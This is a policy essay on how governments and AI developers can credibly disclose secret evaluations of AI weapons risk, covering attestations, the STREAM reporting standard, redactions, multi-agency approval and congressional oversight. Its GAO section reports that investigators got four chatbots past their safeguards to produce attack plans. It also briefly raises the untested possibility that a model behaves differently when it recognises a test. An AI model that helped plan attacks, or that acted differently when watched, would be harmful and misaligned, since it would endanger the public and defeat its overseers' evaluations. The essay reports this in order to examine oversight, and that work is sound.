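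In the invented example from earlier sections, an outsider who thought a strong and a weak test equally likely put the chance of danger after a rule-out at 11.1 percent. Suppose the outsider learns from the attestation that former designers spent 640 hours on the tests, and raises the chance of a strong test to four in five. The test would then miss an average of 6 of the 20 dangerous models, and the chance of danger after a rule-out would fall to 6 in 78, or 7.7 percent. If the attestation instead showed that two people spent a day on the tests, the outsider might lower the chance of a strong test to one in five. The test would then miss an average of 12 dangerous models, and the chance of danger would rise to 12 in 84, or 14.3 percent. The short statement leaves the estimate at 11.1 percent in both cases, so an agency with a poor test has a reason to prefer it.

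An agency with a good test has the opposite incentive. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that when sellers can easily prove the quality of their goods, buyers should suspect those who stay silent. Classification weakens this inference, because even an agency with an excellent test may be unable to publish its questions, but it does not justify withholding harmless facts such as the hours worked. Officials might also have legitimate grounds to remove the sentence about the one to three months from the long statement, since it could hint at where the model is most useful.

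### STREAM

STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is the nearest thing to an agreed checklist for such facts. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover what a test is meant to show, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

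STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can describe a bad test in full and score well. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first version is also limited to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not cover expert red-teaming or uplift trials, which provided most of the evidence for Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

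The standard lets a developer omit a sensitive detail without losing points if it shares that detail with an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, says so in its report, and includes a statement from that party. The rule is sensible, but it sets few requirements for the statement beyond relevance to the omitted information. In one of the standard's model texts, an invented company writes that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods "in detail" and confirmed its risk category. The text doesn't mention what the experts did not see or whether any of them disagreed, and the account comes from the company, not the experts.

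STREAM guards better against moving thresholds. For full marks on one criterion, a developer has to say what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered these in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party also works for secret tests. An agency can give a witness the threshold before testing starts, and the witness can later confirm that the agency kept to it, without revealing what it was.

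*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three earlier reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Opus 4 report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any single test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

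There were seven criteria that no report met. None of the reports included an example question, gave full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what concrete results would have overturned its conclusion. Secrecy alone does not explain these gaps, since the graders would have accepted a third party's attestation in place of a sensitive detail.

One of their examples shows why a witness has to state exactly what the testers asked. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version that requires finding every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. An attestation that "the new model did no better than the old one on a virology test" would have been true of OpenAI's version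 but would have hidden the improvement on the harder one.

### The mock weapons claim in the NeurIPS proposal

In their proposal to the NeurIPS conference, Vishwarupe and colleagues go further than STREAM by specifying who should sign and what the signed text must contain. For claims whose evidence is too dangerous to publish, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence in a secure facility. Most would be staff of national AI safety institutes or academics without recent funding from AI companies. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words with the paper. The statement would assess whether the evidence justified confidential treatment, list caveats, recommend limits on the wording of the claim, and name the host institution and any members who had stepped aside.

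Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its main claim is that the model stays below a threshold for "medium uplift" on 2,400 secret prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules, the definition of the threshold and access to the model. It finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats:

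- An AI model graded the answers, and it disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample. The paper did not include this error in its threshold calculation.
- The testers used simple prompts and did not give the model software for planning and carrying out longer tasks, so the claim does not cover such uses.
- Nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

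These caveats help readers decide what to discount, but the public summary omits both the model's score and the threshold, so nobody outside the panel can tell whether the caveats matter. An 8 percent error rate over 2,400 prompts would mean about 192 disputed grades. If the threshold were 240 dangerous answers and the grader counted 150, that many errors could mean the true count was above the threshold. If the grader counted 5, the errors would matter much less, unless it systematically missed dangerous answers.

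A second claim in the same mock paper, this one with public figures, says that training "reduces" the model's refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent. Vishwarupe and colleagues evidently meant that refusals increased. Any careful reader can catch this slip from the numbers, but only the panel could catch a similar one in the secret claim.

| Fact about the test | STREAM | NeurIPS proposal |
|---|---|---|
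| Model version | Required | Required |
| Safeguards on or off | Required | Required in the scope statement |
| Question asked | Required, including the type of attacker | Required as part of the list of claims |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Methods and limits on computing resources required | Type of method required; hours not mentioned |
| Threshold | Required, with credit for fixing it in advance | Panel sees it; its statement need not give it |
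| Confidence | Statistical uncertainty and notable doubts required | Uncertainty in scores and panel's caveats required |
| Dissent | Notable disagreements among evaluators required | Not mentioned |
| What the witness did not see | Developer names what it shared | Doubts caused by limited access required |
| Who paid | Not required for witnesses | Limits on funding; members who stepped aside named |

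Neither system was designed for a government agency that holds evidence the developer cannot see. STREAM assumes that the developer writes the report and shares its secrets with the witness. For NNSA's tests of Claude, the agency would have to answer these questions itself.

### What readers can infer from a redaction

A redacted report has an advantage over a summary because readers can see where something is missing. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". It falls between appendices on levels of protection and on keeping the model's files secure, so it probably concerns safeguards rather than the model's knowledge of weapons. The next appendix begins on the same page, so Anthropic published very little of this one, but readers cannot tell how long the original was. When a system card describes experts' conversations with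 a model without printing any of them, nothing marks what the company left out.

Readers still have to guess why an editor removed a passage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a report has 100 passages, half of them unfavorable to a rule-out. An honest editor removes 40 for security reasons, 20 favorable and 20 unfavorable. A self-serving editor removes the same 40 and the 30 remaining unfavorable passages. The chance that a removed passage is unfavorable is then 50 percent with the honest editor and 71 percent (50 of 70) with the self-serving one. A reader who thinks one editor in four is self-serving should put that chance at 58 percent.

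The text that remains after redaction can also be evidence of the editor's motives. A purely self-serving editor would remove all the bad news, so any that remains counts in the editor's favor. Anthropic kept several results in its card for Mythos 5.1 that weaken the card's conclusion, which is some evidence that the company did not choose its omissions to protect that conclusion. However, a real editor might leave in a few harmless flaws to seem candid.

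Good labels on redactions leave readers with less to guess. STREAM includes a sample test question with the dangerous parts removed and labels describing each cut, such as four steps of a protocol totalling about 600 words. The sample also lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile and its level of detail as typical, so readers can learn how demanding the test is without seeing the answers.

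A developer can also avoid heavy redaction by writing for two audiences from the start. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a technical annex containing the prompts, the software around the model and the scoring criteria, so that auditors and other developers can repeat the tests. The public text can then be complete without the sensitive material, which goes in the annex.

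A reviewer who has seen the full text of a report can vouch for its redactions, but only by examining them as a separate task. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists two on sabotage, the danger that a model secretly works against its developer, dated October 2025 and March 2026. METR's review of the February Risk Report did not judge Anthropic's omissions, but someone who knew only that METR had reviewed the report might assume that METR had approved them. A reviewer of a redacted report should say whether each redaction fits the reason given for it and whether the removed material would change a reader's conclusion.

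### The rules on redaction

Laws and company policies differ less over what developers may hide from the public than over who gets a fuller copy.

| Rule | Permitted reasons for public cuts | Who can get a fuller copy | What that copy may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with federal or state law | Nobody automatically; the developer must keep the removed material for five years | Not applicable |
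| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy of employees or customers, information that state or federal law controls | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request | Whatever federal law requires the developer to remove |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Protecting the effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office | Whatever national security laws require the developer to remove |
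| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy | Outside reviewers under the policy | Whatever legal prohibitions or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights require it to remove |

California's act helps an ordinary reader most, because it requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The ban does not apply to an independent panel that signs an attestation.

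New York's original text gave officials more access, allowing them to demand a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories publish a summary of their risk report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but the AI Office gets the full report by the time the model goes on the market. European officials may therefore know much more about a company's biological tests than the public does.

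These rules cover only documents that a developer holds, so they do not apply to most of NNSA's findings on Claude. Their exceptions for federal or national security law could remove even the summary figures that Anthropic has.

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request the agency's own report, but the agency can withhold classified information and Restricted Data. It must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the secrets. It must also mark how much it removed and under which exemption, unless the marking itself would do harm. A requester who gets an almost entirely redacted document can sue, and the judge may read the original in private, although courts usually defer to agencies on national security. A request for the number of testers, the dates and the model version would be more likely to succeed than a request for the results.

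### GAO's findings without methods

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released a report that withheld its methods but published its findings and its subjects' objections. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) concluded that Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini had each produced information that could help someone plan an attack, within 12 hours of testing. Investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tested two of the products on a bombing scenario and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid. The tests concerned attacks by individuals with conventional means, not state weapons programs, so they are useful here only as an example of partial disclosure.

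GAO randomly labeled the products A to D and did not disclose which was which. It withheld the prompts and techniques investigators used to get past the safeguards because it was concerned that others could repeat the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). It printed one of the plans only as a redacted re-creation. It did publish the scenarios, the time taken, the kinds of information each product gave, and how investigators checked that information with experts and site visits. The checks found errors, including inaccurate maps.

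GAO also printed the four companies' comments as appendices. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported Anthropic's objection that the tests did not measure uplift because GAO had not compared the results with what someone could find without AI. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between the products. OpenAI complained that readers could not always tell which details had come from ChatGPT and which from the investigators or their outside research. GAO pointed to the description of its methods and stood by its finding.

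The objections helped readers because the companies could check more than the public could. GAO withheld its prompts from the public, but OpenAI, which had a strong motive to discredit the findings, could examine the prompts in detail. It reviewed 325 of the test responses and reran the prompts behind them on a newer model, which it said refused more often.

A secret rule-out usually has no such critic. If NNSA finds that a model gives no dangerous help, neither the agency nor the company has much reason to look for mistakes. A panel reviewing a rule-out could assign one member to argue that the model is dangerous. It could then publish the best argument that can be declassified, together with the agency's reply.

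GAO's findings depended less on its hidden methods than a rule-out would, because one verified example is enough to show that a product can give harmful information. GAO ran one test per product. By the usual 95 percent standard, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent, but it still shows that the safeguards can fail. A rule-out is only as good as the search behind it, so an agency that followed GAO's practice and published a rule-out without its method would be withholding the more important part.

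### Sharing the full text with selected readers: H5N1

Another option is to publish a redacted text and give the full version to people who need it. In 2011 and 2012, the US government tried to arrange this for two papers on bird flu.

Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, and submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would receive the full papers. The journals were willing to consider this if the government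 set up a workable system for sharing the full papers.

No system was ever set up for sharing the full paper only with researchers who had a legitimate need for it. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, and what to do if one of them passed the paper on. The work was unclassified, and US policy since 1985 had been to leave basic research open unless the government classified it. Officials therefore had no ready legal category for a paper that only some scientists could read. Any copy held by a federal agency might also be open to a freedom of information request. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks, such as Indonesia, had supplied virus samples for research and expected to share in the results. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before he could send his revised paper abroad for publication.

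In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu experts, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly set up a system for selective sharing. In March the US board reviewed revised versions with additional explanation from the researchers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

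The planned redactions failed partly because so many people had a plausible claim to see the full text. Flu researchers and health officials around the world wanted to use the methods, for example to look for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Checking a rule-out takes far fewer readers, perhaps a dozen, who only need to judge the evidence and can then return it. For classified evidence, the clearance system also settles who may legally be excluded, which the H5N1 negotiators could not do.

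It is still hard to let outsiders check evidence that is dangerous but not classified, such as the experts' conversations with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can share it under confidentiality agreements and sue anyone who breaks one, but then the company decides who may check its work. If a government chose the reviewers instead, it would need a legal basis for giving the material to some scientists and refusing others, and a way to protect its own copies from freedom of information requests. Under California's SB 53, certain reports that developers send to state officials are exempt from public records requests, but the law does not set up a list of outside scientists who may read them.

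## Approval by several agencies

A government can ask several of its agencies, rather than one auditor or panel, to approve a rule-out. A statement that the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security all agree sounds more convincing than one from NNSA alone, but it deserves more belief only if the agencies could have reached different answers. An outsider usually can't tell whether the agencies ran separate tests or all relied on the same one.

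### What a second signature adds

Suppose three agencies assess a model, and the government announces a rule-out only if none of them raises an alarm. Each agency misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If all three rely on the same test, they miss the same models, and the chance stays at 20 percent. An outsider who thinks the two cases are equally likely should use the average, 10.4 percent, which is 13 times the figure for independent errors.

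The table applies this to the invented example from earlier sections, in which 20 of 100 models are dangerous and a test raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the harmless ones.

| Who signs | Chance that a dangerous model gets through | Share of harmless models wrongly stopped | Chance that a ruled-out model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 20% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Three agencies, one shared test | 20% | 10% | 5.3% |
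| Three agencies, even chance of a shared test | 10.4% | 19% | 3.1% |
| Three agencies, independent tests | 0.8% | 27% | 0.3% |

Independent tests make a finding that a model is harmless much more believable, but they also wrongly stop more than a quarter of the harmless models. Officials may try to avoid this by having agencies share a test or letting one agency overrule the others, but either choice gives up much of the added credibility.

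Different agencies' evidence often overlaps only in part. They may write their own questions but use the same method of getting answers from the model, or the same intelligence about what a foreign weapons program lacks. Suppose each agency has a 20 percent chance of a miss, with 15 percentage points due to a shared flaw and 5 to the agency's own mistakes. Two agencies would reduce the chance of a miss to 15.3 percent and three to 15.0 percent, but adding more could not reduce it below 15 percent.

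Several agencies can approve an assessment that rests mostly on one source. In their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, US intelligence agencies judged that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological agents. Most of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, with whom American officers had almost no direct contact. He later admitted that he had made the story up. The agencies' agreement was not independent confirmation, because nearly all of them relied on him.

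### Pooled expertise

The TRAINS Taskforce brings agencies together to build better tests. The Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024. Its initial members included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share expertise and equipment, develop new evaluation methods, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

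Joint work of this kind produces one strong test instead of several separate ones, which can be better when no agency could do the job alone. Suppose three agencies working separately would each catch only 30 percent of dangerous models, because one understands warheads, another language models and the third what foreign programs need. Even if their errors were independent, all three would miss a dangerous model 34 percent of the time (0.7³). A pooled test that caught 80 percent would miss only 20 percent.

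Separate tests compare better with a pooled test once each agency can run a good test by itself. If three agencies each caught 80 percent, a pooled test would have to catch 99.2 percent to do as well. For nuclear weapons, few agencies are likely to reach that point, because the Energy Department's laboratories hold most of the expertise in warhead design. More agencies can test for biological and chemical risks, because much of the relevant science is unclassified and several departments have their own laboratories.

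A joint announcement from the taskforce would carry the names of several departments but could be based on a single set of questions and transcripts. Outsiders should treat it as one test by a well-qualified team and ask how good the test was, instead of counting the departments.

### One benchmark and one decision-maker

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is relevant here for how it divides a secret assessment among agencies. It covers the cyber capabilities of AI models but not nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a decision under it that a model is below the threshold does not rule out a risk from those weapons.

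The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs three departments to jointly build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments are the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, the president's science adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the Commerce Department's testing center.

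The director of the NSA then makes the determination alone, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other Defense Department officials. It is slightly unclear from the wording whether "determination" means setting the threshold or judging each model. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to include the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold.

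The order's lists of officials are also narrow. It names NIST for consultation on the design of the process but not on the determination. This part of the order does not name the Energy Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, although they hold much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons and dangerous diseases. A clause on coordinating with "other agencies, as appropriate" would allow their involvement but does not require it.

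Other agencies provide less protection when they can only advise than when each can block approval. Suppose the deciding agency and two advisers each ran an independent test that missed 20 percent of dangerous models. When the deciding agency missed one, at least one adviser would object 96 percent of the time. If the deciding agency's director overruled half of those objections, 0.2 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5), or 10.4 percent, of dangerous models would be approved. The rate would be 20 percent if the agency decided alone and 0.8 percent if all three agencies could block approval.

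The order probably gives less protection than this calculation suggests, because it calls for one benchmarking process, so the advisers may all be discussing the same score. They could still argue about whether the threshold is sensible or whether testers made a serious effort, but they would have no result of their own to compare with the NSA's.

A mistake at this stage would also be hard to notice. The threshold decides which models the framework covers, so a dangerous model that scored below it could reach the market without the government's early review. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

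Companies may feel pressure to cooperate even when cooperation is called voluntary. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says the shutdown lasted 19 days and thinks laboratories probably cooperate because resisting would be worse for them.

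### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework that implements the order by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. On 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified and the framework itself as unclassified but private. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

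Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models (those the public cannot download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either criterion. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, which would make the results more relevant to the public product. Various administration officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

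That last detail leaves open the most important question, which is whether several officials would each run a test or all read one report. Officials could also read "national security risks" to include weapons of mass destruction, but the order itself authorises a benchmark only for cyber capabilities, and no published document extends it to weapons.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of executive power, sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser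 and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

The government withheld everything in a further response on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site about the government's letter and index, reports that the 30 records total 60 pages. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials claimed three exemptions for it. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged material such as internal advice.

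If both accounts are accurate, the government considered the text unclassified in August, though it chose not to publish it, and at least partly classified by October. The index may also describe the document more strictly than officials did in conversation. Courts generally apply Exemption 5 to drafts and advice, and are less willing to apply it to a policy an agency has adopted. The government can still win on either of the other exemptions. As of early November, nobody outside the government and the companies it had briefed could check the framework's rules.

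The argument for a secret benchmark is strong. Hickok accepts that classification keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A published set of cyber tests could also expose unpatched vulnerabilities.

These reasons apply much less to the framework. Publishing who decides, how long a review may last and what happens if two agencies disagree would not show anyone how to attack anything. Officials had also shown the text to companies, several of which compete with one another. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Forlini found no clear explanation of whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside input.

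De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades the US government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but it kept its assessment methods classified. She wants officials to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and what standard of evidence applies. Each review would have a deadline and a short list of possible outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay. Officials would publish the number of models reviewed and the results every year.

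The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can read the length of a key in a product's specifications, but a dangerous ability appears only when someone tests for it. A public threshold based on computing power would be easier to apply, but De Mooy acknowledges that developers can make a model more capable without using much more computing power. She would use a published number only to decide which models to examine, and then use capability tests to judge danger. A similar split would suit weapons assessments, since the government could publish what kind of help it considers dangerous and the outcome of each review while keeping the test questions secret.

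### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI, the government's most public tester of commercial AI, stopped publishing its model assessments about a week after Trump signed the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop while agencies implemented the order. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI was still testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies, and that the White House had told it to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

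Some administration officials resented Cairncross's role because they thought the order directed a new group to do what CAISI already did. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, argued for strengthening the center. The halt may have been meant to last only until agencies decided who would speak for the government. But according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the center, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing in November. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

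The halt in publication affects weapons assessments as well as cyber ones, because the center leads the government's unclassified work on biosecurity and chemical weapons. Before the halt, the center could publish, but outsiders could never count on it to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

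The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The center had no permanent director, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which would help it run better tests. If both happen, the center might test more models with better equipment but have less freedom to contradict an agency that the White House supports.

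Agencies that share a superior can all make the same error, just as agencies that share a test can. Suppose three agencies run independent tests, but a White House office sometimes wants a model released and gets all three to withdraw their warnings. If that happened for one dangerous model in ten, a dangerous model would have at least a 10 percent chance of approval, however good the tests were. All federal agencies ultimately answer to the president, so no arrangement inside the executive branch removes this problem. Having agencies with different heads, budgets and professional cultures still makes it more likely that someone will object and that outsiders will hear about it.

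In October Trump added a coordinating body. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an interagency Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, that will direct federal policy on AI and report on its risks and opportunities within 120 days. Coordination can stop agencies from repeating one another's work or giving companies conflicting orders, but it also pressures them to settle their differences before anyone outside hears of them.

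### The yearly assessment of the nuclear stockpile

The United States has a much older procedure in which several officials vouch for a secret conclusion about nuclear weapons. The country stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and since the mid-1990s senior officials have had to assess each year whether the existing warheads are still safe and reliable. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 2002.

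The heads of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories each write an assessment, as does the commander of US Strategic Command, the military command that would use the weapons. Each must say whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve any problem. The laboratory heads must also use "red teams", which include experts from outside the laboratory, to challenge the work. The secretaries of energy and defense must pass the reports to the president unchanged, but they can add their own comments. The president then sends the reports and comments to Congress.

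The rule against changes matters more than the number of signatures. A secretary who disagrees with a laboratory director can say so, but cannot remove the director's view or merge it into a softer joint statement. The reports are classified, so the president and Congress can see any disagreement, but the public cannot.

Each laboratory director's letter covers the weapons and parts that the laboratory is responsible for. For a given warhead, Los Alamos or Livermore covers the nuclear components and Sandia covers most of the others, so the three letters are not three judgments on the same question. Red teams and reviews by the other design laboratory provide some independence, but all three laboratories depend on NNSA for most of their weapons work, and their scientists rely on data from many of the same past tests.

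Stockpile assessors also have better evidence than AI testers. Technicians take apart sample warheads every year to look for ageing, and physicists can compare their simulations with records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Weapons experts testing an AI model may have no known dangerous model to check their tests against.

### Designing a joint weapons rule-out

Los Alamos and Livermore both have warhead designers, so NNSA could ask each laboratory to test the same model separately. Each would write its own questions, try independently to draw out dangerous answers, and submit its result before seeing the other's. This would cost more than one test and take more of the time of scarce experts. It could also produce more false alarms, but the laboratories could investigate any disagreement together after submitting their results.

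NNSA would still supervise both laboratories, so a second opinion from outside its chain of command would have to come from elsewhere, such as one of the research centers with other sponsors that could serve as auditors.

Readers would learn much more from a published vote than from a joint verdict. Suppose three agencies with independent tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and raise false alarms on 10 percent of harmless ones, and the government clears a model if no more than one agency objects. In the example with 20 dangerous models out of 100, readers who know only that a model was cleared should put the chance that it is dangerous at 2.6 percent. If the government publishes the vote, they should put the chance at 0.3 percent when no agency objected and 9 percent when one did.

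It also matters which agencies object. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies believed that Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for ordinary rockets. The classified estimate recorded their objections. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but did not reveal that they included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts. After the invasion, US investigators concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

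When agencies rule out a weapons risk from an AI model, officials could publish each agency's vote, whether it ran its own test, and whether it saw the others' results before deciding. If a source must stay secret, officials could still disclose the dissenter's expertise. On a nuclear question, a warhead designer's objection should count for more than a cybersecurity official's, and approval from an agency that only read someone else's report should add little.

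## What legislators can see

Members of Congress can demand evidence that agencies withhold from almost everyone else, and they do not answer to the president. A legislator who has read the secret tests behind a rule-out could therefore give a more independent account of them than a second agency could. But many members never read such material, and those who do can disclose very little of it.

### Access in the US Congress

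Members of Congress do not need security clearances to see classified information, because the executive branch accepts their election in place of a background check. Members of the House must also swear an oath of secrecy first. To see a particular file, a member of either chamber still needs a reason, usually a seat on a committee that oversees the agency holding it. That agency has a large say in whether the member's reason is sufficient.

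The Atomic Energy Act requires the Energy Department to keep the committees that oversee its nuclear work "fully and currently informed". A member of an armed services committee could ask NNSA, which is part of the department, to explain its tests of Claude, and the agency would find it hard to refuse outright. Such briefings are usually private and leave no public record.

Different committees oversee different parts of the evidence:

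| Evidence | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA's nuclear tests | Armed Services; Appropriations | Armed Services; Appropriations |
| CAISSI's tests | Science, Space and Technology | Commerce, Science and Transportation |
| Intelligence on foreign weapons programs | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| The NSA's cyber benchmark | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
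| Developers' own tests | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science and Transportation |

To judge a nuclear rule-out, a legislator would want NNSA's results, the intelligence on what foreign programs lack, and the company's account of its model. No committee has clear authority over all three. Some senators sit on both the armed services and intelligence committees and can combine some of this evidence. But the members who know most about AI often sit on the science and commerce committees, which have the weakest claim to see nuclear secrets.

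Legislators can sometimes read the classified material of committees they don't sit on if they seek it out. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a classified annex containing a spending schedule with the force of law. Any senator may read the annex under the Senate's rules.

Aides, unlike members, need clearances. The House has generally allowed each member only two cleared aides in the personal office, and those aides need further authorisation from the Energy Department to see Restricted Data. A member without a suitably cleared aide has to read a technical file alone in a secure room, and can't take it away or ask an outside statistician whether the sample was too small. Committees have more cleared staff, but few of them specialise in both weapons and language models.

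Congress could get more help from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose covert tests of four chatbots used no classified evidence. GAO also has auditors with nuclear clearances, who regularly review NNSA's programs and write classified reports with public versions. A committee could ask them to examine NNSA's testing of AI models. NNSA would not have chosen these auditors, though they would probably need help from experts in warhead design.

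### What a member may repeat

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a debate or committee. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But the House or Senate can still remove members from committees, or even expel them, for revealing secrets, and agencies may tell those members less afterward. Most members would also hesitate to reveal something that might help a weapons program.

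Legislators who keep classified information secret can only hint at it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. He could not reveal the interpretation. Two years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden had been right, but in 2011 voters could not tell whether he was exaggerating.

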